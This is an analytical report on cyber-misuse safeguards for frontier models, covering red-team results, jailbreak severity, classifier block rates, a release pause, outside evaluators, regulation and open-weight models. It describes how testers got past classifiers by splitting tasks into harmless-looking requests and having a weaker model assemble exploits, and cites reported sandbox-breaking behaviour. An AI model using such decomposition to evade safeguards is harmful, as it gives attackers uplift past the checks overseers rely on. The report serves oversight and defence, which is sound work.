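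In the other ten attempts, the testers had split the task into requests that each looked defensive or educational, much as the operators of the 2025 espionage campaign had done. They never gave Fable 5.1 the target or the overall aim. Six attempts produced no working exploit. In the other four, the testers got one by adding a second, less capable model. In three, that model assembled the exploit from material Fable 5.1 had written. In the fourth, on the Log4Shell flaw of 2021, Fable 5.1 wrote several components and ran the script that combined them, while the second model wrote the part that aimed the attack.

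Anthropic pointed out that the weaker model always supplied the critical steps, and it expected such models to do about as well without Fable 5.1. This may be true, especially for a flaw as well known as Log4Shell, but the company reported no test of it. A simple test would give the weaker model the same tasks, human help and number of attempts, but no access to Fable 5.1. If it succeeded less often, the difference would be uplift that Fable 5.1 had provided without triggering the classifiers.

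The other two testers found less. 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker tried to extract information with 200 harmful or dual-use questions and succeeded on two, both dual-use. It also got the model to find flaws in sample code and sometimes to write inputs that demonstrated them, which Anthropic allows, but it did not get any working exploits.

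#### What "critical severity" leaves out

Anthropic wrote that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, and still had none for Fable 5 or Opus 5. Critical is the top level of the severity scale that Anthropic drafted after the dispute over Fable 5. The company's example of a critical jailbreak is one that is easy to find and turn into an attack, and that works across many tasks on a model that gives high uplift.

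Very few jailbreaks would meet all of those conditions. If an intelligence service spent weeks developing a broad jailbreak and told nobody, the jailbreak would score low for discoverability and might not count as critical, even though the service is among the attackers most able to use it. Anthropic did not report how many jailbreaks it had found at the levels below critical. Its statement is good evidence that no powerful, low-effort jailbreak was circulating in public, but much weaker evidence about private ones. Anthropic described jailbreaking its safeguards as extremely difficult "though not impossible".

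### Fable 5.2: fewer blocks and a better bug finder

Version 5.2 was cheaper and faster. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable's strong cyber and biology safeguards made it possible to offer the model to everyone. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Fable 5.2's classifiers produced about 60% fewer cyber blocks than Fable 5.1's in early testing, and that Anthropic considered the safeguards just as robust.

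The fall in blocks benefits users, but it doesn't by itself show that the classifiers improved. Suppose they used to block 1,000 cyber requests, 50 of them from attackers, and now block 400. If Anthropic removed only false alarms, all 50 dangerous requests are still blocked. If it reduced blocks on harmless and dangerous requests by the same proportion, 30 of the 50 now get through. Blocks fall by 60% in both cases, so the safety argument depends on Anthropic's separate claim about robustness.

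Mythos 5.2 was better at finding flaws than version 5.1, which had shown no gain. It rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 without safeguards. A Mozilla engineer said it had roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's discovery results in scans of Firefox. A security firm told Anthropic that every other leading model it tested had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs. If Fable 5.2 still lets anyone search source code, as Fable 5.1 does, much of this improvement is available to attackers who target open-source software. The comparison with older models that made this permission look harmless in September would then no longer hold.

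In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the system card, Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, makes the broader complaint that Anthropic gathers data, sees the numbers rise, and then judges whether a model has crossed a threshold without having said what number would have changed its mind. In his example, from biology, graders estimated that expert teams' work with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, and Anthropic still found that it had not reached the next threshold. Mowshowitz agrees with that decision and thinks most such decisions turn out well. His objection, which AI Lab Watch made to inability arguments in 2025, applies just as well to safeguards.

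### The release pause

Amodei disclosed the pause on 30 November in an essay calling for AI legislation. He wrote that Anthropic had examined its misuse classifiers and found them "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", according to Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. The company had postponed some launches and would resume general release once the classifiers improved.

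The essay also described other delays, and some press coverage did not distinguish between them. The six weeks in Johnson's headline apply to training. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and that no particular incident prompted the delay. Anthropic had also limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. The pause in general release, also reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), has no fixed length.

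The pause matters because Anthropic acted on a failed safeguard argument. In every such argument they had published for a general release since February, OpenAI and Anthropic had concluded that the safeguards were sufficient. Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the public in the spring, but it had no suitable safeguards to assess then. In November it had classifiers in daily use on Fable 5.2 and decided that they were not sufficient for any stronger model.

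This also fits the two previous releases. Anthropic had described Fable 5.1's safeguards as comparable to Fable 5's, and Fable 5.2's as equal to Fable 5.1's, while the underlying model kept improving. Safeguards that stay the same will eventually fall short of a standard that rises with capability. OpenAI had published no higher standard for Astra than for its earlier models, so Amodei's statement is the clearest sign that a developer applies a higher standard to more capable models.

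Amodei gave this only a sentence or two in an essay, and did not put a number on the standard there or say how far the classifiers fell short. The term "misuse classifiers" also covers biology, so hacking may have been only part of the problem. Outsiders can't tell how much improvement would be enough, or whether Anthropic would have made the same decision if a competitor had been about to overtake it.

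The statement is more credible because postponing products is expensive, especially for a company with new shareholders. Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks earlier, raising $81 billion. However, Amodei was also arguing for a law that would block the release of models whose safeguards lag behind their capabilities, and the pause gave him an example to cite.

Developers normally publish a system card when they release a model, but they usually publish nothing when the safety argument fails and they hold the model back. The public record therefore consists almost entirely of arguments that developers judged successful, and nobody outside the companies knows how many failed.

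### Who can check a safeguard argument

In September, Amodei conceded that although Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) treats the remark as an admission that a long report may still be incomplete. Several kinds of outsider now see more than the public does.

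| Who checks | What they can see | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Protected models, and for some OpenAI models the monitor's reasoning and exact policy | Mostly short summaries in developers' system cards |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Models and safeguards, sometimes before release | Little; its verdict on Fable 5 came from Anthropic |
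| Contracted red teams | The protected model | Hours, attempts and results chosen by the developer |
| Embedded evaluators | Much of what employees can see | The evaluators' own reports, with redactions |

The AI Security Institute has the best record of finding problems, including its jailbreak of GPT-5.3-Codex's safeguards in February, so its absence in September is noticeable. The cyber section for Fable 5.1, like the card for Astra, reports no attack by the institute on the safeguards. The institute did test version 5.2, but the contents list in Mowshowitz's commentary places that work in the card's chapter on alignment. The institute may have attacked these safeguards without anyone publishing the result, but readers can't tell from the cards.

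CAISI has tested both models' hacking skills and their safeguards. In July, Anthropic promised to work more closely with the US government on research and pre-release testing. But the public saw only CAISI's favourable view of Fable 5's safeguards, not the methods or figures needed to judge it.

#### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators are a newer idea. Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and Accenture what it calls employee-like access. Amodei committed the company to this in the autumn, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for the law to require such access, along with risk assessments and independent testing. Someone inside the company could in principle see the drafts, failed classifiers and disagreements that never reach a system card, and might have been able to observe the decision behind the November pause.

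METR's work on another subject shows what this kind of access can add. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR used internal data to estimate how much faster the company's models were improving. In a related review, it said that Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) had understated the acceleration. Anthropic's report was public only in redacted form, so an outsider with only the published version would have had trouble reaching METR's conclusion.

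METR's report also shows the limits of the arrangement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. A similar report on cyber classifiers would probably have even more redactions, since details of what a classifier misses would directly help attackers. Readers would then have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. That is an improvement because METR doesn't sell the model, but METR still depends on access that Anthropic grants voluntarily.

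None of these outsiders can stop a release, and for now each company decides whether its own safety argument succeeded. Amodei suggested that new legislation could let a federal body decide when a pause is warranted, and he wants mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license.

#### What the law requires

California and the EU both require developers to explain their safeguards, but the EU requires more. California's SB 53 requires large developers to have a safety framework that describes how they review whether their safeguards are adequate before a release and how they use outside assessors. They must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment for each new frontier model. The law sets no minimum for how well a safeguard has to work, and developers can redact details for security reasons. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose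 models to test them adversarially and reduce systemic risks. Its Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show compliance, lists cyber offence as one of those risks. Signatories must explain in writing why the remaining risk is acceptable, use safeguards that withstand attacks such as jailbreaks, and generally bring in independent evaluators. This comes close to requiring a safety case, but the full report goes to the EU's AI Office and not to the public. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models with fines. Anthropic uses its Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its duties in both places.

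### The limit set by open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, where the developer can't enforce classifiers or bans. Users can also train the model not to refuse, or download a copy from someone who has already done so. After release, the developer can't fix jailbreaks in copies people have already downloaded, or withdraw those copies.

Developers of open-weight models therefore can't rely on a safeguard argument. They have to show either that the model can't add serious harm even after attackers retrain it, as OpenAI tried to do with gpt-oss in 2025, or that attackers already have something just as good. Inability is still the main argument available to these developers, although the leading companies gave it up in 2026.

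The inability argument was probably becoming hard to sustain for open-weight models too. In October 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* how far these models trailed the best closed ones. The table applies that gap to three releases.

| Closed model | First release | When an open-weight equal would be due |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | August to early September 2026 |
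| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | October to early November 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | March to early April 2027 |

These dates are rough because they rest on an estimate for the whole field, which may not hold for each model or stay constant over time. A model can also catch up on benchmarks before it catches up in real attacks. If the estimate is about right, though, open-weight models had by the autumn reached the level of GPT-5.3-Codex, the model for which OpenAI could no longer rule out High cyber capability. These open-weight models had no safeguards that could stop a determined user.

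#### What this does to claims about uplift

The uplift from a closed model shrinks as open-weight models improve, even if the closed model and its safeguards stay the same. Developers will therefore increasingly be able to make the kind of comparison that Anthropic made with Kimi K2.7 in July.

Once attackers can get the same help elsewhere, it is reasonable to relax a safeguard on an old model, because the safeguard still blocks defenders but does little to stop attackers. This doesn't mean the overall risk is low, since attackers still become more capable.

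Attackers can also get more uplift from a closed model by combining it with an open-weight one. In the Trajectory Labs tests, Fable 5.1 supplied harmless-looking pieces and a weaker model did the work that the classifiers would have blocked. An attacker could use an unmonitored open-weight model as the weaker one. As open-weight models improve, they need fewer and less suspicious pieces from the closed model, so the classifiers have less to detect. Testing the closed model alone will miss this added uplift, so developers should let red teams use the best open-weight model available and measure what the two models can do together.

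#### How much time defenders get

Safeguards on a leading model can still give defenders time to repair flaws. A gap of six to seven months before an open-weight model matches it is long enough to repair many of them, if defenders get the leading model early and act on what it finds. Anthropic's rules for Mythos Preview allowed up to 135 days between reporting a flaw and making it public. If software makers use all of that time, only flaws reported in roughly the first seven to eleven weeks become public before the open-weight model arrives, and users still have to install the fixes.

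The pause in general release may help if vetted defenders receive the new models in the meantime, because they would then have the models for longer before the public does. If nobody outside Anthropic gets the models, the pause delays defenders too. Either way, it doesn't slow the developers of open-weight models, who can use the time to catch up, so the value of one company's pause depends on whether others follow. Amodei hopes they will, and wrote that such steps are meant to show that responsible practices are possible and to put pressure on the rest of the industry.

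### What misuse data can show

Tests before release can only predict how safeguards will perform, so the obvious check is to look at real attacks. Johnson also reported for CyberScoop that Britain's cyber agency and security companies were tracking a rise in AI-assisted hacks in 2026. Google had identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped to develop. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all said they were banning or disabling accounts.

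This evidence confirms that the threat is real but doesn't show whose safeguards failed, if any did. Google could not say that the attacker had used Gemini. Investigators usually see the attack but not the conversation that produced it, so the same exploit could come from a jailbroken closed model, a series of innocent-looking requests, or an open-weight model on the attacker's own computer. One would expect AI-assisted attacks to rise if enforcement were failing, but also if it were working well and had pushed attackers towards open-weight models.

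Developers' own figures have the opposite problem, because developers know which model the attacker used but count only the attackers they noticed. If a company bans 50 hacking groups in a year, it may have caught half of 100 or a quarter of 200. A higher number the following year could mean more misuse or better detection, and a lower one could mean that attackers gave up, left, or learned to hide. Detected cases, such as the 2025 espionage campaign, are probably also more conspicuous than most.

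#### Estimating what goes unnoticed

Ecologists estimate the size of animal populations they can't fully observe by comparing two independent samples and measuring the overlap, and the same method could help here. In an invented example, a developer bans 60 hacking groups that used its model. Investigators working for victims separately identify 40 groups that used it, and 12 appear on both lists. The developer therefore caught 30% of the groups the investigators found. If it caught the same share of all the groups that used the model, there were about 200 in total, and it missed about 140.

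The method assumes that the two lists are independent, which is doubtful. Careless attackers are more likely to appear on both, so the overlap would be too large and the developer's detection rate would look higher than it is. The investigators also have to know which model the attackers used. Developers and national cyber agencies could improve the estimate by sharing technical traces, but both now keep this information largely private.

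Unannounced test attacks by a red team avoid some of these problems, because the developer knows how many there were. Even 20 attacks would be informative. If staff caught all 20 in time, the developer could be 95% confident that they would catch at least 86% of similar attacks, because a team with a lower detection rate would catch all 20 less than 5% of the time. The result would still depend on how closely the test attackers resembled real ones. The cyber safeguard evidence in the Astra and Fable 5.1 cards includes no such test.
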